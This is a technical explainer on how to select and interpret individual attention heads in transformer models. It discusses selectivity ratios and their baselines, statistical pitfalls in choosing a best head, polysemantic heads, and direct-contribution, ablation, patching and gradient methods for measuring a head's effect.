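If we multiply each position's weight by the length of its vector, a position with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 scores 0.3. To get a corrected measure of focus, we can divide the scores by their sum and compute the entropy of the result.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators, commas and full stops received large attention weights but generally contributed little to the heads' outputs. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing BERT's attention to separators had little effect on its predictions.

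Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but attention weights had almost no relationship with word frequency. BERT therefore limited the influence of common words mainly through the shorter vectors its heads copied from them, which an attention heatmap can't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected scores also matched source words with their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

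The scores still don't account for the vectors' direction. If a head gives equal weight to two positions whose vectors have equal length but opposite directions, both positions get a high score, but the head's output is zero. Measuring the length of the complete output, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did, solves that problem. But a long output can still raise the logit of a different token or lower the logit of the one we want to explain.

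We can see what is missing by writing out the direct contribution. Let u be the row of W_U that gives the logit for "door", and θ_j the angle between u and v_j. With the normalisation held fixed, position j contributes:

$$a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert \cos\theta_j$$

Entropy and the largest weight use only the first factor, while the corrected score uses the first two. None of the three includes the angle, which determines whether the copied vector favours "door".

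Suppose three heads each give "key" a weight of 0.5 and copy a vector of length 3 from it, and u has length 1. All three have a corrected score of 1.5 at "key". If the cosines between their copied vectors and u are 0.8, 0 and −0.8, the first head adds 1.2 to the "door" logit, the second adds nothing and the third subtracts 1.2.

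## How is a head's selectivity measured, and against what baseline?

A head's selectivity is its attention to one named kind of position, such as the previous token, divided by its average attention to other positions. Unlike focus, selectivity depends on which position gets the largest weight, so a researcher has to guess which kind of position a head attends to before measuring its selectivity. The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline in the denominator. With some baselines, it can rise from about 2,000 to 25,000 when a head's attention to its target goes from 90% to 99%.

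### From a guess to a ratio

Suppose a query position has n source positions, and S is the set of k positions that fit the guess. The selectivity is:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{j \notin S} a_{ij}}$$

A value of 1 means the head has no preference for the targets. In the "door" example, H2 scored 12 for "opens" but 0.44 for "key", so a low score may mean only that we guessed the wrong targets.

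The guess can also be too narrow. The usual induction score, for example, counts only exact repeats of the current token. Luger and colleagues reported in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers do something fuzzier, which the score doesn't track. One such head attended most strongly from the word "gleam", although that word had not occurred earlier in the text.

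To measure a head over many texts, we can average either the attention weights or the ratios from each text. Suppose a head sees 101 positions in each of two texts, and gives the target 0.99 of its attention in one text and none in the other. The separate ratios are 9,900 and 0, which average 4,950. If we average the attention weights first and then divide, we get 98. Averaging the weights first is safer here because it stops one text with a tiny denominator from determining the result.

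### A screen for six patterns

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a single-author preprint, Xu screens every head in a model for six patterns. The table shows each pattern's target at the second "cat" in "the cat sat . the cat".

| Pattern | Target position | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token | "sat" |
| Previous-token | the position just before | second "the" |
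| Duplicate-token | an earlier occurrence of the current token | first "cat" |
| First-token | the start of the text | first "the" |
| Self | the query position | second "cat" |
| Local | the positions two to five places back | first "the", first "cat", "sat" and the full stop |

In a text this short, the local targets include the targets of three other patterns, so the example couldn't distinguish the patterns. Xu uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, with filler before and after, and ends with A again. A model that does induction should predict B.

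A head gets the label of its highest-scoring pattern if that score is at least 30. It needs an induction score of at least 50 to count as part of a model's induction circuit. The threshold for previous-token heads is 100 because their scores are much higher. Xu took the value of 50 from an ablation experiment on Pythia 410M, an open 410-million-parameter model, and used it for other models.

To find out how high scores go by chance, Xu repeated the induction measurement 500 times for each model with a random position as the target. The noise floor, the 99th percentile of these scores, was below 2 in all five models Xu checked, far below the other thresholds. In Pythia 410M, 18.5% of the heads, or about 71 of 384, scored above the floor for the real induction target, but only 11 scored 50 or higher.

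By definition, 1% of the random scores exceed the floor, so we would expect about four heads in a model of that size to pass by luck. Most of the 71 probably have some real preference, but passing is weak evidence about any particular head. Passing also only rules out having no preference, so a head that favours recent tokens would pass on any text where the target tends to be recent.

### The printed formula and the reported scores

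Xu prints this formula for selectivity, where T is the number of tokens in the context and k the number of target positions:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

The denominator, which is the same for every head, is the weight each non-target position would get if the head spread its attention evenly over those positions. The numerator can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed T − k, the number of non-target positions. With one target in a 256-token sequence, that limit is 255.

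Many of the reported scores are higher. In a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2 small's design but different training data, L6H9 has a previous-token score of 27,776, and the highest induction score is 681. In Pythia 1B, one head has a previous-token score of 98 million.

The denominator must therefore be attention that Xu measured at other positions. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, one head gave its target 0.146 of its attention and scored 42, while another gave its target 0.139 and scored 43, which would be impossible if both had the same baseline. The companion paper *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that early in Pythia 1B's training the baseline was too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, which left the ratios undefined. A uniform baseline of 1/255, or about 0.004, would not cause this problem.

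Measured attention is a reasonable baseline, but it changes how the score behaves. The next table compares the two baselines for one target among 256 positions. The last column assumes that the measured average covers all 255 other positions.

| Attention to the target | Score with the uniform baseline | Score with the measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26 | 28 |
| 0.50 | 128 | 255 |
| 0.90 | 230 | 2,295 |
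| 0.99 | 252 | 25,245 |
| 0.999 | 255 | 254,745 |

Between the last two rows, the head's attention to its target rises by less than one percentage point, which would barely change what it copies, but the measured-baseline score rises tenfold. The score grows without limit as attention to the other positions approaches zero.

Xu reports that three models each have exactly one head with an extreme previous-token score (23,634, 27,776 and 81,792) and suggests that this is a real regularity. On the same assumption about the baseline, all three heads give the previous token between 98.9% and 99.7% of their attention, so they are all nearly perfect previous-token heads and the large differences between their scores mean little. Pythia 1B has two previous-token heads with scores above a million, so it doesn't fit the pattern.

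Extreme scores also distort averages. Xu compares several ways of ranking the heads in the 124-million-parameter model, partly by the mean selectivity of each method's top five heads. The preferred method reaches a mean of 5,791, compared with 155 for an alternative, but a single head, L6H9, accounts for 96% of the higher mean. The other four heads average about 295, which is still above 155 but by a much smaller margin.

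A head can score high with a modest share of its attention. The table below shows the share a head needs to reach each threshold. As before, the average covers all other positions.

| Threshold | Attention needed with 256 positions | Attention needed with 40 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

A threshold of 50 can't be carried over from Xu's test sequences to a short sentence. In a 256-token sequence, a head can meet the threshold and join the induction circuit with 16% of its attention on the target, while in a 40-token text it needs more than half.

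Two safeguards for a selectivity ratio are a minimum for the attention itself and a floor under the denominator. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) uses both when screening for heads that attend from the last word to "John" in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". Each head's score is its attention to "John" divided by its attention to "Mary", with a small constant as the lowest allowed denominator. To pass, a head must score at least 2 and give "John" at least 0.1 of its attention.

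The screen ranks the heads that pass by how much attention they give the token, not by their ratio, and this changes which head comes first. In Pythia 1B, the top-ranked head gives "John" 0.50 of its attention but has a ratio of 3.7, the lowest of the top five. The head with the highest ratio, 13.0, gives "John" only 0.32. Neither ranking establishes that a head matters to the output. In the same model, removing heads selective for the correct name made the predictions slightly more accurate.

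### One label per head, or one pattern for all heads

Labelling each head by its highest-scoring pattern works tolerably when the patterns are fairly balanced. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu labelled 28 of the 30 top-ranked heads: 14 self, nine previous-token and five induction. When Xu repeated the labelling at five query positions, 11 of the 14 self labels and seven of the nine previous-token labels stayed the same, so about a fifth of these labels depended on the query position.

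The method breaks down when most heads attend to the first token. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.80 of its attention, the induction target 0.15, and the remaining 254 positions 0.05 combined. Its first-token score is 1,020 and its induction score is 45, so it gets the first-token label. Attention to the first token is often just attention that isn't needed elsewhere. If that is true of this head, the label describes the unneeded attention and omits the position the head copies from.

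Xu found a head of this kind in Pythia 410M. L11H14 has a first-token score of 287 and an induction score of 124, which is more than twice the threshold for the induction circuit. It is labelled a first-token head, but removing it alone halved the model's performance on induction.

In the larger models, the first-token label can hide some of the strongest induction heads. At the end of training, 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78% of those in OLMo 1B have this label. By Xu's counts, these include all eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia and all 16 in layer 4 of OLMo. A search for heads labelled "induction" would therefore miss Pythia's L4H4, one of only three heads in that model with an induction score of at least 50, and OLMo's L4H12, one of two with at least 100.

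Skipping the layers with many first-token heads doesn't help. The first two layers of these models had no first-token heads at any stage of training that Xu examined, but every layer with a head scoring at least 30 for induction also had at least one first-token head.

The alternative is to choose one pattern and screen all heads for it, whatever else they do. When Xu did this for induction in Pythia 410M, 11 heads scored at least 50. Only one of the 80 heads that Xu had ranked highest by another measure had "induction" as its best label. Some of the difference comes from searching 384 heads instead of 80, but the single-pattern screen also finds heads like L11H14 that do two things.

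Screening for one pattern still requires deciding whether the average for other positions includes the first token. In the invented example, the induction score is 45 with the first token included and 762 without it. As with focus, leaving it out can favour heads that hardly attend to the target. A head that gives 0.96 of its attention to the first token and 0.01 to the target would score 85. A reported ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which positions the average covers and how much attention the target received.

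### How far ahead is the top head?

Even a sound score may not single out one head. If two heads score nearly the same, calling the higher one "the" induction head suggests a distinction the measurement doesn't support. The scores of the next few heads therefore matter as much as the top score.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* gives such scores for GPT-2 small. Each score is a head's average attention to the target, with no baseline, over 128 sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The table shows the six highest scores for each pattern.

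| Pattern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.703 | 0.660 | 0.133 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Previous-token | 0.988 | 0.533 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.422 | 0.408 |
| Induction | 0.936 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.474 |

Only two duplicate-token heads appear to score far above the rest, although the researchers count three. The third, L0H1, has a fifth of the second's score. It scores 0.918 for attending to its own position, so "self" would describe it better. The researchers say that scores for the other two patterns decline more gradually.

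L4H11 scores well above the other previous-token heads, so it would be reasonable to show it as the clearest example. The scores after it decline slowly, with no obvious cutoff. The top four induction heads score within 0.022 of one another, and the large drop comes after the fifth. L5H1 leads L5H5 by only 0.009, so choosing it as "the" induction head would be close to arbitrary. Any of the five would illustrate induction equally well, and a figure that shows one should mention the other four.

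Converting these scores to ratios would exaggerate the gaps between heads. With 199 other positions, an attention weight of 0.988 gives a measured-baseline ratio of about 16,400, and 0.533 gives about 227. L4H11 gives the previous token less than twice as much attention as the runner-up head does, but its ratio would be 72 times as high.

When scores decline slowly, the number of labelled heads also depends on the cutoff. The researchers considered the top ten heads for previous-token and induction and labelled those that didn't already have another role. So L5H0 counts as an induction head with a score of 0.425, but L10H1 doesn't, despite its higher score of 0.474, because an earlier study had given it a different label.

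Xu's larger models show the same dependence on the cutoff. Lowering the induction threshold from 50 to 30 and then to 10 increases Pythia 1B's circuit from three heads to six and then to 11. In OLMoE, a model that uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters at a time, thresholds of 50 and 30 select the same four heads because no head scores between them.

### Simpler rules as baselines

Clark and colleagues (2019) examined how attention patterns in BERT correspond to linguistic properties. Average attention to other positions is a weak baseline for claims about grammar, because grammatical relations often connect neighbouring words. A previous-token head attends from a verb to its subject whenever the subject comes just before the verb, as in "cats sleep".

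A head's selectivity can be compared against a fixed-offset baseline, which ignores the text and always picks the position a set number of words away, such as one word back. The offset should be the one that gives the most correct answers, since a weak baseline would be too easy to beat.

Suppose, in an invented test, that a head's largest weight falls on the verb's subject in 70 of 100 sentences, and that always choosing the word before the verb would be right in 65. We can't tell what the head does without knowing which sentences it gets right. It might be right in the same 65 and in only five of the other 35, in which case it mostly follows position. Or it might be right in 40 of the 65 and in 30 of the other 35, which would be good evidence that it tracks subjects. The 35 sentences where the subject isn't the word before the verb are the informative ones, and a selectivity ratio averaged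 over all 100 would mix them with the rest.

### A copying score and two mistaken readings

Selectivity measures where a head looks. A copying score measures what the head does with the tokens it finds there. Elhage and colleagues introduced it as the imperfect summary by which they counted copying heads in a one-layer model. The score starts from the matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E, which gives the effect of attending to each token on the logit of every token. With λ for the matrix's eigenvalues:

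$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_m \operatorname{Re}(\lambda_m)}{\sum_m |\lambda_m|}$$

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only rescales. Here it is a mixture of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to this mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. The score ranges from −1 to 1. For example, eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 give (3 + 1 − 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6.

The numerator, the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, equals the sum of its diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the amount by which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. A positive score therefore means that the head copies on average, though it may suppress some tokens. The score does not measure how strongly the head copies, because shrinking the whole matrix a hundredfold would leave the score unchanged.

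One experimenter used this score on a character-level transformer with six layers of four heads each, trained on the works of Nietzsche. Head 0 in the last layer was a natural head to examine because it scored 0.615, while the next highest of the 24 heads scored 0.35.

The head was doing induction. In test sentences, it usually attended to the character that had followed the previous occurrence of the current character. When the experimenter replaced "cat" with "dog", its attention moved from "a" to "o". When nothing in the text repeated, it attended to the first position. The head copied the quotation mark more strongly than any other token, which had suggested that it might keep track of open quotations, but in that case it should have attended to unclosed quotation marks.

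Brackets looked more promising. Attending to an opening bracket raised the logit for a closing bracket, and attending to a closing bracket lowered the logit for an opening one. A head that matches brackets would need to do this, but it would also need to find the bracket that is still open. In "A (B (C) D", that is the first bracket, yet the head gave more weight to the second, which was already closed. The head's behaviour fit the rule "attend to the latest bracket" better than any rule about matching.

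This was the experimenter's first project in the field, and the tests used only a handful of handwritten sentences, so the results suggest that the head does induction but don't establish how often. One sentence with a repeat didn't produce the expected pattern. The copying score also assumes the head reads token embeddings directly, but a head in the last of six layers reads input that five earlier layers have already changed.

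Both mistaken readings began with accurate measurements of what the head copied. The wide margin in the copying score was a good reason to examine this head first, but only the attention tests could show which characters it would copy from.

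## Does the chosen head do the same thing on other text?

The chosen head often behaves differently on other text. It may have fit the first text by luck, in which case the pattern disappears on the next one. Or it may have a real role that one kind of text shows only in part. Testing the head on more text of the same kind exposes a lucky fit, but finding the rest of its role requires other kinds of text.

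### Luck among many heads

Suppose each head has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n heads passes is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 71% for the 24 heads of the small character-level model and 99.9% for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The table shows how these chances change with stricter tests.

| Chance that a given head passes by luck | At least one of 24 passes | At least one of 144 passes | Expected passes among 144 |
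|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 99.9% | 7.2 |
| 1% | 21% | 76% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 0.1 |

Heads in one model aren't independent, since they process the same texts and later heads build on the outputs of earlier ones. If lucky passes tend to occur together, the chance of getting at least one is lower, but the expected number stays the same. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests and works whether or not the tests are independent. To keep the chance of any lucky pass at 5% or less with 144 heads, each head would need to pass at about 0.035%.

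Testing 144 heads for six patterns takes 864 tests, of which about 43 would pass by luck at a 5% threshold. Xu acknowledges this problem and first narrows down the heads with a score that doesn't use the patterns, based on how many directions a head's output varies in from text to text. With 30 heads left, there is still a 79% chance that at least one passes the test for a given pattern by luck at 5%. Xu's thresholds are far stricter than 5%, so lucky passes are less of a concern there than for someone browsing 144 heatmaps of one sentence.

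Luck also inflates the best head's score. A measured score is the head's true average plus an error that depends on which texts the researcher used. Picking the highest score favours heads whose errors were large and positive. Suppose 144 heads all give nouns exactly 0.30 of their attention on average, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring head will score about 0.43, although it is no different from the others. On new texts, we should expect it to score 0.30.

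Using four times as many texts would halve the errors and bring the best score down to about 0.37. Inflation also matters less when one head stands out. GPT-2 small's clearest previous-token head was so far ahead that it would almost certainly come first again in a new sample. The model's top induction heads were nearly tied, so a different one could easily come first.

### Choosing on some texts and measuring on others

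The usual remedy is to choose the head on one set of texts and measure it on another. The errors that raised the head's score on the first set don't carry over to the second, so its score there is a fair estimate.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used this method to study how language models count. They showed models one letter at a time and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. To see where a model attended when it answered, they needed heads that attend to the letters, and they chose them in four steps:

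1. They divided the conversations into two halves.
2. In one half, they ranked the heads in five layers by their attention to the letters.
3. They kept the smallest set of heads that accounted for at least 90% of that attention.
4. They measured those heads only on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Xue and colleagues did this in four models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. They selected 15 heads in each of two models and 17 in each of the other two for the part of the study where models played several games in a row. For heatmaps of single conversations, they again used heads from the opposite half, so they couldn't pick heads that happened to make a particular heatmap look good.

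The method guards against selecting heads by luck, but both halves used the same task and wording, so it can't show whether the heads would attend to letters in an ordinary paragraph. It also selects heads by attention alone, which, as Xue and colleagues point out, doesn't establish that they influenced the answer.

### Keeping ten heads instead of one

Another remedy is to keep several of the best heads. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) does this to estimate a language model's confidence in its answers. A common confidence score averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which gives the date in a sentence as much weight as the name that answers the question. The paper instead prompts the model to judge its own answer and weights each token in the average by the attention it receives from the chosen heads.

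Each head weighted the tokens differently and so gave a different confidence score. The researchers tested every head on 1,000 questions, measuring how well its score separated right answers from wrong ones. They then averaged the attention of the top ten, because with only 1,000 questions, noise could easily decide which head came first. Averaging around ten heads helped most. The best head alone did better than weighting every token equally, but worse than the ten together.

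A 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads ranked almost the same on 1,000 questions from one set as on the rest of that set, with a rank correlation above 0.97. This doesn't guarantee that the same head comes first both times, because a correlation over 1,024 heads mostly reflects the large differences between good and bad heads, while the order of the top few depends on small ones.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, measured how often the best head changes between sets of questions. Their method is meant to make answers more factual by contrasting a model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer, which it picks by the entropy of the attention. They tested each of 32 head numbers alone in LLaMA-7B on five random sets of 100 questions. Head 6 came first in three sets, second in another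 and outside the top three in the fifth. Heads 1 and 26 came first in the other two sets.

If all 32 heads were equally good, some head would win at least three of the five sets less than 1% of the time, so head 6's advantage is probably real. But a researcher with only one of these sets would have had a two-in-five chance of naming a different winner. Also, "head 6" here refers to several heads, because the method compares layers and combines the heads with that number in all the layers it considers.

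A top-ten list of heads is only as reliable as the scores used to rank them. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the top ten heads in two versions of a model, one with most of its weights set to zero. On one set of test cases, the overlap was 0.666, about the value for two lists that share eight of their ten heads. But many heads had identical scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made each list. Breaking the ties at random sharply reduced the overlap.

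Lin and colleagues also chose heads using questions about supplied passages, then tested them on two sets of general-knowledge questions with no passage. Averaged over three models and both sets, these heads improved the score by 1.2 points out of 100, about 40% of the 2.9-point improvement from heads chosen on general-knowledge questions. Their results also varied much more with the sample of questions used to choose them.

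Averaging ten heads helps predict whether an answer is right, but it doesn't identify which of the ten to show in a figure. For choosing that head, the useful part of the method is the list of heads with scores measured on new texts.

### Testing a role over many sentences

A claim about what a head usually does needs a test over many sentences. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) developed one for BERT's 144 heads in *The heads hypothesis*. For each head and each proposed role, they calculated a selectivity score over 1,000 inputs. They assigned the role to the head only if its average score was significantly above 3 at the 5% level.

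A few unusual sentences can inflate a head's average score, so the average also has to pass a significance test. In a made-up example, a head scores 2 on 90 sentences and 20 on the other ten. Its average of 3.8 looks like a pass, but the scores vary so much that the p-value is 0.07 and the head fails.

A head can pass the test with a significant average even if it doesn't play its role in a typical sentence, let alone in the one we want to explain. With 1,000 sentences in the same proportions, the average would be just as high but much more certain, so the head would pass easily while still scoring below the threshold in nine sentences out of ten. The share of sentences in which the head plays its role is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

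Pande and colleagues tested attention heads for four roles in each of four copies of BERT, each trained further for a different task. They ran 576 tests per copy, all with the same 5% cutoff. Luck probably accounts for few of the roles, because only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, meaning that nearly all the heads clearly passed or failed.

On average, 73% of the heads attended to BERT's special symbols, and many of these had other roles too. About 71% of the heads that followed grammatical relations also counted as attending to nearby words. When the roles were divided more finely, into nine, one head in the middle of the network had eight. A heatmap of one sentence could make such a head look like a specialist in any one of its roles.

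A head's label can also change from one position in a text to another. In Xu's check of the 124-million-parameter model, 11 of 14 "self" heads (79%) and seven of nine previous-token heads (78%) kept their label at all five positions, from 50 to 255. Most of the changes were between these two labels. With so few heads, the true rates could plausibly be from about half to more than nine in ten. Xu couldn't test induction heads this way because the repeated token comes only at the end of each sequence.

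The choice can also be unstable when researchers measure effects instead of attention. Researchers often search for a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, by estimating how much each component affects the output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the result can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same source, and can change substantially when they reword the same input. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one fast search method was sensitive to changing only the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a slower method, visiting the heads in each layer in a different order led to substantially different circuits.

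*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats importance scores as estimates from a sample of inputs and notes that researchers seldom report the uncertainty in these estimates. They could report it by repeating the choice on many random samples of the texts and giving the share of samples in which each head ranks first.

### What a wider range of text shows

Sampling more of one kind of text can't show what a head does on other kinds. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, the interactive tool behind the Zambia example, to show a single head's attention across a large, varied collection of text. They used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a large commercial model. Earlier studies had described some of these heads based on one task.

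One of these was an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width. At the end of a line, it attends to the previous line break. On other text, it does two unrelated things. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". The model also splits long words, and in "interpretability" the head attends from "ability" to "interpret". A head that does unrelated things on different texts is called polysemantic.

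To check that the three behaviours were separate, Luger and colleagues looked at the directions in which the head's queries, keys and outputs varied most. The behaviours formed distinct clusters in each. They regard this check as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. A stronger test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that together they reproduce the original head.

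Even with years, the head's behaviour was narrower than it looked. When the researchers tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that a heatmap of "1776" could not have shown.

A second head had a broader role than its name suggested. An earlier study called it an answer-selection head because it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts in which it was most active contained such a question. The head also worked on sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. In each case, it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat.

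This time the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples in detail, and their description of the head was too loose to test. They could have checked a precise description against every text to look for exceptions.

The same kind of broadening happened with the head that attended strongly from "gleam". It attended to the line break after "dream" because its queries and keys matched the vowel sound instead of the word. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

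A third head scored very well on constructed sentences, but what it does on ordinary text is poorly understood. It seemed to attend to whatever didn't belong. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi and not to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. To test the idea, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Random choice among the five cities would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

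The head's weights support this result. Luger and colleagues compared its query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the mean from each set. The cosine averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities and was close to zero for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the cosine between a country and its own cities was +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reversed its sign.

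Yet the pattern was hard to find in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. Another 185 sentences of the same form would probably give about 98% again, so testing on them wouldn't have revealed that the pattern is hard to find in ordinary text.

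### Choosing a head for one pair of tokens

A researcher can explain one prediction without knowing everything a head does. HeadVis also lets researchers start from a pair of positions, rank all the heads by how much attention each head gives that pair, and check what the top head writes to see whether it copied anything relevant.

In "the cat sat . the cat", we could start by ranking the heads for the pair "sat" and the second "cat". An induction head should rank near the top, and its output should raise the logit for "sat". To find out why it attended to "sat", we would rank the heads again for the pair "sat" and the first "cat". This second ranking should reveal the previous-token head that made the match possible.

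Luger and colleagues used this route in the Zambia example to explain why the third head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a". They analyzed the attention score and found that information about Zambia at the "a" had contributed most. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the nonprofit's name, so they looked for a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso". This led them to the earlier head, and its output confirmed that it had written the information.

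Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.10, almost as low as the 0.08 with "Zambia". Both results fit the idea that the head attends to words that don't belong. The researchers then tried the other 51 African countries. Most got much more attention than Zambia, but the median was only 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia explains only part of the 0.87. The example may also have stood out because its attention was unusually high, which is the same selection effect that inflates the score of a head chosen as the best.

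Ranking hundreds of heads on almost any pair of tokens may turn up several that attend strongly, some for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Checking what a head writes rules out many of these, but a later head may still not use the information. In the Zambia example, the swaps changed the later head's query but not the earlier head's output at "a". To test the earlier head's role, a researcher would have to remove its output and see whether the attention to "a" fell.

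## Which head actually changed the prediction?

The head that changed the prediction most is the one that did most to raise the predicted token above its rivals. Two ways of finding it can give different answers. The first is to calculate how much each head's output adds directly to the token's logit. This covers every head at once but omits each head's effects through later layers. The second is to change a head's output and run the model again. This includes those effects, but the change also alters what later layers compute, which can hide the head's original contribution.

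### Calculating direct contributions

Choosing a head by direct contribution takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the text and record every head's output at the query position.
2. Divide each output by the divisor that the final normalisation used on this text.
3. Take the dot product of the result with the predicted token's row of W_U.
4. Do the same with the row for a rival token, and subtract.
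5. Rank the heads by the difference.

With o_h for the output of head h, s for the divisor and "window" as the rival of "door", the score is:

$$\text{score}_h = \frac{(u_{\text{door}} - u_{\text{window}}) \cdot o_h}{s}$$

Without a rival token for comparison, H4 comes first in the "door" example, with 46% of the heads' combined contribution, against 40% for H3, 12% for H2 and 2% for H1. But softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a head that adds 1 to every logit has no effect on the prediction. Suppose H4 also adds 1.40 to the logit for "window", while H3 adds only 0.20. Subtracting these amounts from what each head adds to "door" leaves H4 with a score of 0.10 and H3 with 1.10, which puts H3 first. H4 mostly helped the model predict something that opens, while H3 helped it predict "door" in particular.

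The ranking could change with a different rival, so a caption should name the rival used. When there is no obvious rival, we can subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) does.

Readers often want to know which word mattered, and they can find out without choosing a head. Summing all four heads' contributions by source position gives "key" 65% of the total and "opens" 20%. This answer is exact in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model it identifies only a position, as the Zambia example showed.

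*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive program that ranks heads for a single prediction. For each head, it shows a contribution map beside the attention map. The contribution values add up to the head's importance at that step instead of to 1, so the map for an idle head like H1 would look almost blank. The program also lists the tokens whose logits the head raises and lowers most. The importance score measures only how much of the layer's output a head supplies, so the list is worth checking to see whether that contribution favours the predicted token.

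Direct contribution leaves out a head's effects through other parts of the model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect, measured with everything else held fixed, from its total effect, measured when later components can respond. The previous-token head in "the cat sat . the cat" could have a large total effect and no direct effect. When McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model, the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

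### Replacing a head's output

Researchers measure a head's total effect by replacing its output and running the rest of the model. The replacement they choose determines which question they answer.

| Method | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros | What if the head added nothing? |
| Mean ablation | the head's average output over many texts | What if the head added only what it usually adds? |
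| Resample ablation | the head's output on an unrelated text | What if the head were responding to some other text? |
| Patching | the head's output on a contrasting text | Does the head carry the information that separates these two texts? |

Patching is the most specific test. To test H3, we could run the model on "red knife opens the", record H3's output, and insert it into the run on "red key opens the". If the "door" logit falls, H3 was carrying something that distinguishes a key from a knife. Patching preserves the part of H3's output that is the same on both texts, while zero ablation removes the whole output.

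We can also patch in the other direction, inserting H3's output from the "key" run into the "knife" run. This tests whether H3 alone is enough to bring "door" back, rather than whether the model needs H3. The two tests can identify different heads. Among the heads numbered 2 in TabPFN, Gupta and colleagues found that ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching had its largest effect in layer 6.

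Zero ablation can push the model into a state that no text would produce. In a 160-million-parameter model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head's direct contribution to that logit was positive. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the final normalisation fixed. Resample ablation keeps the head's output realistic, but the result depends on which text the replacement output comes from. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement texts for each prompt because single replacements gave noisy results.

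### Gradients as a shortcut

Testing all 144 heads of a model like BERT takes 145 runs per text, including one with nothing removed. Michel (2020), in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, describes a cheaper estimate that he and his colleagues published in 2019. They multiply each head's output by a mask, ξ_h, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is gone. The importance of a head is the average size of the gradient of the model's error, L, with respect to its mask:

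$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

One forward and one backward pass give this number for every head. The gradient measures how the error would respond to a slight weakening of the head, and the method extrapolates linearly from there to full removal. This extrapolation is exact for a logit in a one-layer attention-only model with the normalisation held fixed, where the gradient equals the head's direct contribution. In deeper models it is approximate, but it includes effects through later layers.

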